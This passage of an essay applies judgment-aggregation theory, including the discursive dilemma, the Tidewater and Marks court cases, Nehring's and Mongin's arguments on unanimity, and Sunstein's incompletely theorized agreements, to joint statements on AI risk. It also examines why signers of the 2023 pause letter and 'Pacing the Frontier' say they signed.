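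A premise-based procedure gives a group a conclusion along with supporting reasons that outsiders can examine and challenge. But the group may adopt a conclusion that few or none of its members believe. The employees, for example, would buy the electrocution guard even though all three opposed it.

The procedure also requires members to agree on which claims are premises, and they may not. Most people would treat "AI systems will escape human control" as a premise and "AI could kill everyone" as a conclusion. But a researcher who is very confident that AI won't kill everyone may reason backwards and reject a premise because it supports that conclusion. List and Pettit point out that the claims themselves don't determine which ones are premises, so somebody has to choose. If the group decides the claims one at a time and lets earlier results settle later ones, whoever sets the order can affect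 the outcome.

Members can also gain by lying. Judge B believes that there was a breach but that the defendant owes nothing. Under a premise-based procedure, the defendant will lose if Judge B votes honestly. If Judge B votes that there was no breach, a majority will reject that premise and the defendant will go free, which is the result Judge B thinks is right.

A conclusion-based procedure removes this temptation because members don't vote on whether there was a breach. It also produces a result that most members accept, and it works even when members share no line of argument. But the group can't explain its decision, and the decision gives little guidance for the next case. Which of the two procedures gives the correct answer more often depends on how reliable the voters are.

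Some theorists prefer not to give priority to either the premises or the conclusion. Gabriella Pigozzi, for example, proposed choosing the consistent set of judgments that is closest overall to what the members think. This is an attractive compromise, but it doesn't decide the contract case, because the three judges' views tie. If the court adopted any one judge's full set of views, each of the other two would disagree with it on two of the three claims, making four disagreements in total. Rejecting the contract, the breach and liability would produce five.

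### A ruling without an agreed reason

In 1949, the US Supreme Court decided a case in which the justices' votes on the reasons did not match their votes on the result. An insurance company from the District of Columbia had sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes "between Citizens of different States", but early in the nineteenth century Chief Justice John Marshall had concluded that the District was not a state. In 1940, Congress passed an act that let the District's citizens bring such disputes to federal court anyway. The lower courts held that the act was unconstitutional and dismissed the insurer's case.

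There were two arguments for the act, and either would have been enough. One was that the District does count as a state for this purpose. The other was that Congress could rely on Article I, which gives it the power to legislate for the District. The justices' opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949) add up to these votes:

| Justices | Is the District a "State" here? | Is Article I enough? | Is the act valid? |
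|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Total | 2 yes, 7 no | 3 yes, 6 no | 5 yes, 4 no |

The act survived by five votes to four, although the justices rejected one argument for it by seven votes to two and the other by six to three. A premise-based procedure would have struck it down. The five justices in the majority disagreed sharply about the reasons. Rutledge joined the judgment but wrote, "I strongly dissent from the reasons assigned to support it". He argued that if Article III had locked the courthouse door to the District's citizens, it was hard to believe that Article I allowed Congress "to pick the lock". He would rather have kept Marshall's rule, which he thought was wrong, than accepted Jackson's way around it.

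In the contract case, each premise had majority support but the conclusion did not. In Tidewater, most justices supported the conclusion even though neither argument for it had a majority, because a justice needed to accept only one of them. Joint statements on AI are more like Tidewater, since one serious fear is enough reason to sign.

The law professor Vladeck, in *Bonus 117 opinions vs judgments*, finds the lack of a supporting rationale the most striking thing about the case. The ruling still took effect. A week later, the Supreme Court told an appeals court that had struck down the same act to reconsider "in the light of" Tidewater. The appeals court could tell that the act was valid but not why, which was enough to decide its own case. The missing rationale would matter more in a new case. The act also covered citizens of Hawaii and Alaska, then territories, and Congress's power over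 the District doesn't directly apply to them. Neither argument had won in Tidewater, so a judge with a case from Hawaii couldn't rely on that ruling to settle it.

The Supreme Court later adopted a rule for such cases in *Marks v. United States* (1977). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that when no rationale has the support of five justices, the holding is the "position taken by those Members who concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds" (quoted in full in Vile 2009).

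The rule works well when one position fits inside another. Suppose four justices would let the police search any car without a warrant, one would allow it only if the driver is under arrest, and four would never allow it. Five justices would allow the search when the driver is under arrest, so a lower court can safely treat that point as settled.

In Tidewater, neither position is a narrower version of the other. Jackson could call his ground narrow because he kept Marshall's reading of "State", and Rutledge could call his narrow because he kept the limits of Article III. Rutledge also thought Jackson's approach was much more dangerous than his own. A lower court that had to choose between them would be adopting reasoning that the Supreme Court had not adopted.

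The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* notes that the Supreme Court has admitted the rule is "more easily stated than applied". Lower courts disagree about whether to compare the opinions' reasoning or their results. Judges who compare reasoning look for an opinion whose logic is also accepted in a broader opinion, while those who compare results look for the opinion whose outcomes most of the justices would endorse, whatever their logic. The two approaches can lead to different opinions, and sometimes no opinion passes the reasoning test, which is stricter.

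The Marks rule can also make a single justice's view binding. In *Freeman v. United States*, a case about prison sentences, the Court split 4-1-4. According to SCOTUSblog, lower courts then disagreed about whether Justice Sonia Sotomayor's lone opinion was the controlling precedent. In 2018, *Hughes v. United States* gave the justices a chance to replace the rule, and Re (2018), in *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae*, directly raised the question of abandoning it. Marceau (2018), in *Opinion analysis*, quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who told the lawyers that if they wanted him to write something better than Marks, "I don't know what to say". The justices found a majority on the sentencing issue and left the rule in place.

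Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule can be saved. The article *Exodus from the Land of Confusion* calls it unworkable and argues the Court should overrule it. Stearns (2021), in *Modeling Narrowest Grounds*, is more sympathetic. He thinks the justices' own behaviour follows a sensible version of the rule, and that the confusion comes from how they have described it. But even a well-stated rule needs some overlap between the justices' reasons, and in a case like Tidewater there is very little.

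Readers of joint statements often treat the mildest signer's position as the group's, which is similar to applying the Marks rule. This is reasonable when each stronger position includes the milder ones. For example, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about how far to slow AI down, but they all accept the request for tools. The approach doesn't work when signers disagree about how AI could lead to catastrophe, because fear of misuse is not a milder version of fear of losing control.

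### Where joint statements fit

Organisers of a joint statement write a text, send it to people they hope will agree, and publish the names of those who sign. This is closer to the conclusion-based procedure than to the other one, because people respond to a conclusion and can keep their reasons to themselves. But it collects less information than a vote does. When a court decides a case by five votes to four, everyone can see that four judges disagreed. A joint statement doesn't record refusals, so readers can't distinguish someone who read the text and disagreed with it from someone who never opened the email.

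The signers are therefore always unanimous, because anyone who disagreed with the statement would not have signed it. The three judges in the contract case could publish one statement that the defendant is not liable, signed by two of them, and another that he is liable, signed by the third. The justices in Tidewater could have published one statement with five names and an opposing one with four. A reader who saw only one of these lists couldn't tell whether it came from the majority.

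A joint statement can include its premises without being a premise-based procedure, which would require a separate vote on each premise. For *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, that would produce 33 tallies, one for each principle, but the declaration has a single list of names. The organisers in effect held one vote on all the principles together and published only the votes in favour.

In the theorem's terms, sincere signers who accept the whole text are like a group that uses a unanimity rule. Their shared judgments are incomplete, because the signers leave undecided every claim that the text doesn't settle, but these judgments can be combined in a way that majority judgments may not be. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of researchers think automation is close and 60% think it is dangerous. Perhaps only 20% think both, so a reader can't combine the findings into a claim about what most researchers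 believe. If every signer of a joint statement accepts two sentences, every signer accepts the pair and can be expected to accept what follows from it. The entailment test therefore works for a whole list of signers as well as for a single one.

The advantage disappears if people sign texts they only mostly agree with. It also doesn't extend across statements. If one joint statement is that automation is close and another is that it is dangerous, only the people who signed both have committed themselves to both claims.

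### What the theorem shows about signers

The theorem applies to groups that need a full set of judgments on connected claims. List and Pettit's examples include a promotions committee, which must judge a candidate's qualifications and experience as well as whether to promote her. Another is a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, which limits what it can consistently say in September about cutting spending elsewhere. The signers of a joint statement can endorse one conclusion without settling why they hold it, so the theorem does not show that such statements are incoherent.

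The theorem shows that every procedure of the relevant kind fails for some combination of views. The signers of a particular statement may instead hold views for which majority votes on the premises and on the conclusion agree, so the theorem doesn't show that they are in a discursive dilemma. Only evidence about their reasons can show whether they are.

The theorem covers requests as well as beliefs, because List allows "accepting" a claim to mean wanting it to be true. It applies less well to claims about risk, because List and Pettit deal with yes-or-no judgments and explicitly set aside credences, meaning degrees of belief. A researcher might give each of three independent routes to catastrophe a 5% chance, for a total of about 14%. She should then say yes when asked whether AI poses at least a 10% risk, and no when asked whether any one route does. On a chart of yes-or-no votes, she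 would seem to accept the conclusion while rejecting every reason for it, although her beliefs are consistent. Anyone who polls signers about their reasons needs to rule out this possibility before reporting a dilemma.

The theorem matters most when somebody speaks for the signers as a group. A journalist who writes that experts want to slow AI down because automation is close and dangerous attributes a collective argument to them. Even if she interviewed every signer, she might find that majorities accepted inconsistent claims. To write her sentence, she would then have to give up one of the theorem's conditions, perhaps by choosing which claims to treat as premises, and the argument would be partly her own.

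The problem is more serious for institutions that grow out of joint statements. The scientists who called in October 2026 for an international body to set and enforce AI safety standards didn't have to agree on why the world needs one. But the body's members would have to decide which dangers its standards should cover, how serious each one is, and which systems to restrict as a result. They would be voting on connected claims for years, and each decision would have to be consistent with earlier ones.

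## When everyone agrees and every reason is disputed

Everyone who signs a joint statement accepts its conclusion, but each reason for it may be one that most of them reject. This can happen with only three signers.

Let Ada, Ben and Cora be the three researchers who each feared a different route to catastrophe. Ada fears loss of control, Ben fears terrorists with an AI-designed weapon, and Cora fears a government that nobody can remove. Each rejects the other two routes. Suppose they also agree that there are no other routes, so AI could be catastrophic if and only if at least one of these dangers is real.

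| | Loss of control? | Misuse? | Concentration of power? | Could AI be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cora | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three people sign the statement that AI could be catastrophic, although each route to catastrophe has one supporter and two opponents among them. Under a premise-based procedure, in which the group votes on each route and derives its conclusion from the results, the same three people would have announced that AI could not be catastrophic, which none of them believes.

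### Overruling a unanimous group

The same clash can happen in reverse. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), the economist Klaus Nehring describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant owes them if he had a duty to take care, was negligent, and his negligence caused the harm.

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
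| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge here has one reason for denying damages, and the other two judges reject it. A panel that votes on the premises therefore has to award damages, even though every judge would deny them. The employees who voted on the electrocution guard had the same problem, and so do Ada, Ben and Cora if we swap yes and no.

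Changing the threshold for accepting a premise can help. If the panel accepted a premise only when more than two thirds of the judges did, it would deny damages. The researchers need a lower threshold. If they accepted any route that at least a third of them believed in, they would never overrule a unanimous conclusion, because when everyone believes in at least one of three routes, at least a third must believe in the same one. But the group would then accept all three routes, so its report would contain the right conclusion and three reasons that most members think are wrong.

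Nehring's theorem shows how limited such repairs are. It covers groups that decide each premise separately and then derive the conclusion by an agreed rule. If the rule involves at least five premises, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient for the conclusion, every procedure except copying a single member will overrule a unanimous conclusion for some combination of views. Very simple rules can avoid this problem. For example, majority voting is safe when the conclusion requires any two of three premises, but only copying one member is safe when it requires any two of four.

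Realistic accounts of an AI catastrophe can easily fall under the theorem, because each route takes several steps. Suppose each takes two, and AI could be catastrophic if both steps on any one route are possible. Here are two groups of three people, with the steps that each person thinks possible:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | AI escapes its developers; nobody can shut it down | AI escapes its developers; terrorists can make the virus |
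| Ben | AI designs a deadly virus; terrorists can make the virus | AI designs a deadly virus; a leader uses AI to keep power |
| Cora | AI replaces soldiers and officials; a leader uses AI to keep power | AI replaces soldiers and officials; nobody can shut it down |
| Could AI be catastrophic? | All say yes | All say no |

In both groups, every step gets exactly one vote. A procedure that counts votes step by step and treats the members equally must therefore reach the same conclusion for both, and so overrule the unanimous view of one group. Nehring used this arrangement, with probabilities in place of votes, to show that asking people for degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem. Similarly, a survey that reported only how many experts accept each step would give identical percentages for a group in which everyone thinks AI could be catastrophic and a group in which nobody does.

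Deferring to specialists doesn't reliably help either. Nehring builds on an example from Franz Dietrich and Christian List to show that a group can overrule its own unanimous conclusion when it defers to different experts on different premises. Suppose Ada is a biologist, Ben studies dictatorships, and Cora works on controlling AI. Each then dismisses the danger in their own field and fears one in someone else's. A group that deferred to its specialists would reject all three routes, even though all three specialists had signed. This pattern would make a list of signers much less impressive, and readers can check for it if they know both the signers' fields and their reasons.

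### Advisers and interested parties

When a group's reasons contradict its unanimous conclusion, it must give up one or the other. Nehring thinks the choice depends on why the members have a say, and he illustrates this with an investment that two people would share equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent things go right, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. Say that a drug must work and a factory must open on time. One investor is 90% sure of the drug but gives the factory only a 10% chance, and her partner believes the reverse. Both put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both the drug and the factory. That gives the project a 25% chance of success, so they should invest.

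If the money is their own, Nehring thinks they should probably decline. Each knows the other's estimates and still believes 25% is wrong, and a liberal would add that people have a right to make mistakes with their own money. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their wishes carry no weight of their own, and their estimates are only information to use on the child's behalf. The best summary of that information may be 25%, even though both trustees disagree with it. Nehring admits this is close to a paradox, since a sole trustee with either set of estimates ought to decline.

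Expert advice is more like trusteeship. A government consults AI researchers for what they know rather than what they want, so on Nehring's view their unanimity should count for little compared with their judgments on each route. But he makes two assumptions that often don't hold for joint statements. The first is that everyone's judgments are common knowledge, while readers of a joint statement usually see only the conclusion. The second is that people's only evidence for the conclusion is their evidence for the premises. An AI researcher might expect trouble because people have little experience of controlling anything more capable than themselves, without having a particular route in mind. Her signature then contains information that a vote on the routes would not capture.

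Signers also have a stake in what they ask for. When employees of AI companies ask for help leaving a race that no company can leave on its own, they are asking partly for themselves. Their agreement matters as a request, whatever their reasons, but it is not evidence that the race is dangerous.

### Spurious unanimity

The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought that agreement without shared reasons had no authority at all. His target was the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he had written in 1997, Mongin argued against it roughly as follows:

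1. An observer, such as a government, needs a reason for favouring one option.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason, since they may prefer it out of mere taste or without considering all its effects.
3. The observer therefore has to rely on people's own reasons.
4. If those reasons conflict, she needs a way to choose between them, and the agreement doesn't supply one.

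Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It leaves the observer free to agree or disagree. She may favour the same option, but only because she has adopted one side's reasons, so the other side's support has added nothing. Mongin treated democratic decisions separately because he thought their authority came from the people's right to govern themselves. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for a joint statement offered as advice than for a petition made as a political demand.

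Mongin's main example is a bridge that everyone in a poor, traditional country wants built to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the neighbour's products and people to end the old way of life, and look forward to that. The others love the old way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. He thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

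*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two men have arranged a duel that either can still call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, which is more than the 0 he gets from no duel, so both prefer to fight.

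Their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. In a 2001 draft of the same paper, the three economists point out that at least one man must be wrong, because if they agreed on the probabilities, at least one would back down. They argue only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to want the duel, not that it shouldn't take place. They also cite a similar case from Howard Raiffa in 1968, in which every expert on a panel may prefer one option even though the average of their probabilities and values favours the other.

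### Reasons that contradict and reasons that merely differ

Mongin's definition covers any agreement among people with different reasons, but in the duel and bridge examples, the reasons contradict each other. The two men can't both be likely to win the duel, and a bridge can't both sweep away the old way of life and leave it intact. Ada, Ben and Cora's reasons differ but are compatible, because AI could escape human control and also help terrorists and dictators. The three researchers disagree about which dangers are real, but their fears could all be justified.

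Mongin's argument is much weaker in their case. Its last step needs reasons that lead the observer to different conclusions, and these all support the same one. An official who can't tell which researcher is right can still conclude that AI could be catastrophic, as long as she thinks at least one of them is right.

A reader can find out which kind of disagreement lies behind a joint statement by asking whether a signer would withdraw on learning that a co-signer's premise is true. A duellist who learned that his opponent was 85% likely to win would withdraw from the duel. The lovers of tradition would oppose the bridge if they learned what it would do to their way of life. But if Ada learned that terrorists really could use AI to build a weapon, she would keep her name on the statement, because she would have a second fear in addition to her first.

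Real signers are harder to classify. Suppose Dana expects AI to outdo people at most kinds of work within five years. Eli thinks companies are overselling unreliable chatbots, which will not improve much but already do harm by giving bad medical advice. Both sign a letter calling for a pause in training larger models. The Future of Life Institute welcomed both kinds of signer on its 2023 letter.

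- If Dana learns that Eli is right about the bad medical advice, she has no reason to withdraw.
- If she learns that he is right about progress stalling, her reason for a pause disappears, and she probably withdraws.
- If Eli learns that Dana is right about what is coming, he has to stop calling the technology oversold. But the harm is still there and he has a new reason to worry, so he probably stays.

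Dana and Eli therefore contradict each other about capabilities but only differ about harms. If Dana is right, both still want the pause, but if Eli is right, only he does. A reader has to apply the test to each premise, using the specific request in the text. If the letter had asked for independent safety checks on chatbots before release, Dana might still have supported it in every case.

Economists have proposed a more formal test that is easier to pass. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) would respect unanimity only if some belief would justify everyone's choice if they all shared it. The duellists fail because no single belief would make both of them fight. Ada, Ben and Cora pass, and so do Dana and Eli, who would both want a pause if they believed that powerful AI was coming and that chatbots already did harm. The withdrawal test is more useful for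 joint statements, because a reader doesn't know which signer's beliefs are true and needs to know what would be left of the agreement in each case.

Neither test catches people who agree on all the facts but want different things. In another version of Mongin's example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the destruction, the "sentimentalists" want only the comfort, and each side accepts the part it dislikes to get the part it wants. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too. The economists who proposed the 2014 test are less troubled by differences in taste, because they think tastes can't be wrong. They seem right about requests, since people often strike bargains like this. But an outsider learns nothing from such a bargain about whether the bridge is a good idea.

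Contradictory reasons should also lower a reader's confidence in the experts. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), all the experts put the same value on a gamble, but some are certain of one state of the world and others of another. The decision maker concludes that her experts are unreliable and takes a safe option, against their unanimous judgment. Dana's and Eli's signatures deserve some of the same suspicion, since at least one of the two signers is badly wrong about where AI is going.

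Pooling the signers' knowledge can undermine a joint statement even when their reasons merely differ. The 2020 paper *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* gives the example of a race between three horses. One person privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and another learns that horse 2 can't. Each gives horse 3 an even chance, but together they know enough to be certain that it will win. Similarly, Ada might know why terrorists couldn't build the weapon, Ben why no government could hold on to power that way, and Cora why AI systems can't escape. Their combined knowledge would then rule out all three routes, and nobody should have signed. But they would vote the same way if each instead knew something the others had missed about the danger he or she fears, in which case all three dangers would be real.

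Hedged wording can produce spurious unanimity even among people who share the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians considering a reform. Both think there is a 20% to 80% chance that events will favour Ann. If they do, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70. Otherwise, Bob gains 30 and Ann loses 70. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann can expect to gain if her chance is 80%, and Bob can if it is 20%. Yet together they lose 40 whatever happens. Signers who agree that society "may need" a policy could be doing something similar, if each has in mind a different future in which the policy turns out well.

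### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Many people would reply that agreement on a conclusion is often enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that the law depends on such agreement. People in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this keeps society stable and lets people who differ deeply show each other respect.

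Mongin and Sunstein were working on different problems, so this doesn't refute Mongin. Mongin asked whether agreement obliges an outsider to agree, while Sunstein explained how people who may never settle their differences can still make decisions together. A government can act on a policy that everyone accepts without believing that their acceptance proves anything.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were writing about a perceived split between researchers who worried about existing problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more advanced AI. They proposed that the two camps cooperate on particular policies when their disagreement looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. They suggested four areas:

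- norms for publishing research that people could misuse
- limits on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- protection of citizens from manipulation.

Protection from manipulation shows how this can work. Someone worried about the present might want it because companies use personal data to steer people's behaviour. Someone worried about the far future might want it because one generation could use AI to impose its values on all later ones. Neither would withdraw their support if they learned that the other was right, so their agreement passes the test.

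Stix and Maas also cite historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of their field, and arguably reduced its political influence. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases can't show that unity causes success. Besides their conclusion, the missile scientists also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked, which they taught to officials.

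A better argument for policies that are acceptable on several premises is that they would still make sense if one of the premises turned out to be false. This gives an official who doesn't know which premise is true good reason to prefer them. Testing AI models before release is a good candidate, because testers can check both whether a model tries to escape and whether it can help design a weapon.

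But people who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Suppose a government proposes to require a license for every powerful AI system and to shut down those without one. Ada and Ben may welcome the plan. Cora might see it as the catastrophe she signed the warning to prevent, since it gives one government control over who has AI. A policy has to pass the test separately, even if all three have signed the warning.

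Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. These agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits, so a new question may suddenly split the partners. They are also stopgaps, and settling quickly on one policy may cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better one. A careless agreement may cover only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds because it discourages open argument about the principle without producing a policy.

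### When a vague request becomes specific

*Pacing the Frontier* is at risk of all three, because its signers left open what "pacing" means. Some of their comments show where they might disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes the governance part won't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Sawyer can therefore help build the tools alongside colleagues who are impatient to use them, but they will disagree when somebody proposes doing so.

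Such disputes have already begun outside the list of signers. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September on a split over calls for a coordinated slowdown. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development. A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed it as a step in the right direction but set out some serious disagreements in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland quotes Amodei's view that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", and takes him to imply that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal.

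The dispute is partly about how long safety research will take. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend, so he thinks a slowdown would have to last many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, which is why he thinks the United States can't slow down alone. People who all fear losing control of AI can still disagree about a premise like this one, and they didn't need to discuss it while they were only asking for "pacing".

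Sunstein's defence fits a specific policy better than a vague request. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also defends agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", as crucial to making a constitution. But a constitution usually comes with courts, which can spend centuries working out what its phrases mean and whose rulings bind people who read them differently. A joint statement has no equivalent body to interpret it. If the US government takes up the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, officials will have to decide whether pacing means a pause or a speed limit, and signers who wanted the other can truthfully say they never asked for what the officials chose.

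## Finding out why people signed

Ada, Ben and Cora, who each reject the dangers that the other two fear, are fictional. A list of names doesn't show whether real signers disagree in this way, so someone has to ask them or read what they wrote about why they signed.

### Interviews with signers of the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the pause letter's earliest signers why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signers and offered two online questionnaires, with 20 and 11 questions, to people who had no time for a half-hour interview. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. But every interviewee read and approved how it represented them, so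 the quotations are probably fair.

Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was even the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Few said they signed because they agreed with most of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the request was wrong and "also that the reasons were the wrong ones". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

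Schneier overlooked a word when he signed the extinction statement, but Vardi knew that he disagreed with the pause letter and signed it anyway. He liked the fact that technology leaders were saying in public that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Other signers also cared more about the letter's effects than its wording:

- Some hoped to help developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.
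- Others wanted to prompt regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."
- Others wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with publicity for the risks even if the moratorium failed.

The participants also feared different things. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it would be too high. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and worried about phishing emails and political polarisation. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries using AI in war, and Reiner thought a few companies were becoming more powerful than most nations. Winfield objected to the treatment of the low-paid workers who moderate online content. Loss of control, misuse and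 concentration of power all appear in the interviews, but the students didn't count how many people feared each one, so a reader can't tell whether a majority feared any particular route to catastrophe.

The questionnaires were more systematic. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a moratorium was necessary and, separately, that it would happen, which distinguishes wanting a pause from expecting one. A question about routes to catastrophe was less useful. It asked whether accidentally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use, so someone who feared both equally could give the same answer as someone who feared neither.

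### The premise that the signers shared

According to Struckman and Kupiec, every signer they heard from did agree that AI development was moving too fast. In a short version of their study for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, they wrote that all the interviewees considered the rapid development and deployment of advanced AI inappropriate and potentially very dangerous.

This is the reverse of the problem with Ada, Ben and Cora. The pause letter's signers shared a premise, but some rejected the conclusion. The interviews therefore show more support among these signers for the claim that development was too fast than for the request for a six-month pause. A journalist who wrote "experts say AI is moving too fast" would have represented these 37 people more accurately than one who wrote "experts want a pause".

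People can also think AI development is "too fast" for different reasons. Koppel thought so because AI might kill everyone. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, thought it unrealistic to expect society to retrain workers quickly enough. If someone found a way to control very powerful AI, Koppel might stop worrying about speed, but Rosman's concern about retraining would remain.

It is harder to know how many other signers shared the premise. Unanimity among a random sample of 37 early signers would be strong evidence that at least nine in ten of the rest agreed, but these 37 chose to reply, and they were only 26% of those contacted. If the 106 who didn't reply had all disagreed, the share of those contacted who held the premise would be 26%. That is very unlikely, because they had all signed a letter that describes an "out-of-control race", so the share is probably much closer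 to 100%.

The word "every" may also be slightly imprecise. In one paragraph of the full paper, the students write that most interviewees mentioned job losses, and then that all respondents were unnerved by the coming changes to jobs. Without published counts for each concern, readers have to trust the summary.

The timing of the interviews matters more for the other findings. Most interviews took place in late April and early May, at least a month after the letter came out. By then, there was no sign of a pause, and critics had said the letter promoted science fiction. Signers who had hoped for a pause might have remembered doubting it would happen, and those embarrassed by the apocalyptic passages had a reason to distance themselves from that language.

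At least one signer had said earlier that he doubted there would be a pause. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, posted on 3 April, O'Callahan (2023), a Google engineer, wrote that he would be delighted by a pause but didn't expect one. Unlike Vardi, he agreed with what the letter said. He took seriously the possibility that AI would destroy humanity, and thought this "alone is a good reason" for the letter's measures. He considered mass unemployment and related problems a sufficient reason too, and worried about malicious people with powerful AI. If most signers were like him, they would each accept several routes, and nobody would need to worry that a majority rejected each route.

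### Comments on *Pacing the Frontier*

More than three years later, some AI company employees explained in public comments why they had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A text copy of the website from launch day, 28 July 2026, preserves 70 of these comments. Here are the reasons and worries they give. Some comments count in several rows:

| Reason or worry | Comments |
|---|---|
| Companies or countries are in a race, or need to coordinate | 40 |
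| People could lose control of AI, or can't yet make it behave as intended | 14 |
| AI could speed up its own development | 11 |
| Society needs time to adapt | 9 |
| People could misuse AI | 7 |
| Power could become too concentrated | 4 |
| None of these | 17 |

Another reader might classify a few comments differently. For example, Joshua Achiam's remark that many AI capabilities are "dual use" is in the misuse row, although he doesn't name a harmful use. The 17 comments in the bottom row include "Think of all we love" and "Seat belts and speed limits save lives", which don't specify a danger.

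The reason commenters give most often is the statement's own point about competition, which explains why companies might need help from governments but not what would go wrong without that help. Only 20 commenters mention loss of control, misuse or concentration of power, and only four mention more than one. One of the four, Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, lists all three.

The other three people who mention concentration of power worry about the remedy. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a slowdown "centralize control of AI into a few hands". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced AI into private systems open to a select few. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas calls his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture (companies bending the rules in their own favour) and is wary of how governments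 might use AI. Like Cora, these three could sign a warning and later oppose a policy based on it.

Some commenters contradict each other. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think AI is developing dangerously fast yet. Prakash Murugesan of Meta writes that the risks of AI improving itself "are here now". An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the advanced security skills of frontier models, while Dawn Song, also at Meta, cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but Song warns that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good.

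Most of these disagreements probably wouldn't make anyone withdraw their signature. The request is modest enough to suit both Murugesan and Hadfield. Hadfield has a more urgent reason to want the tools if Murugesan is right, and there is more time to build them if Hadfield is right.

The counts are minimums, because people who leave a danger out of a short comment may still believe in it. Fourteen of the 70 commenters mention losing control of AI, but none of the other 56 says it can't happen. So the comments don't show that most signers reject any particular route, as most would if they were like Ada, Ben and Cora.

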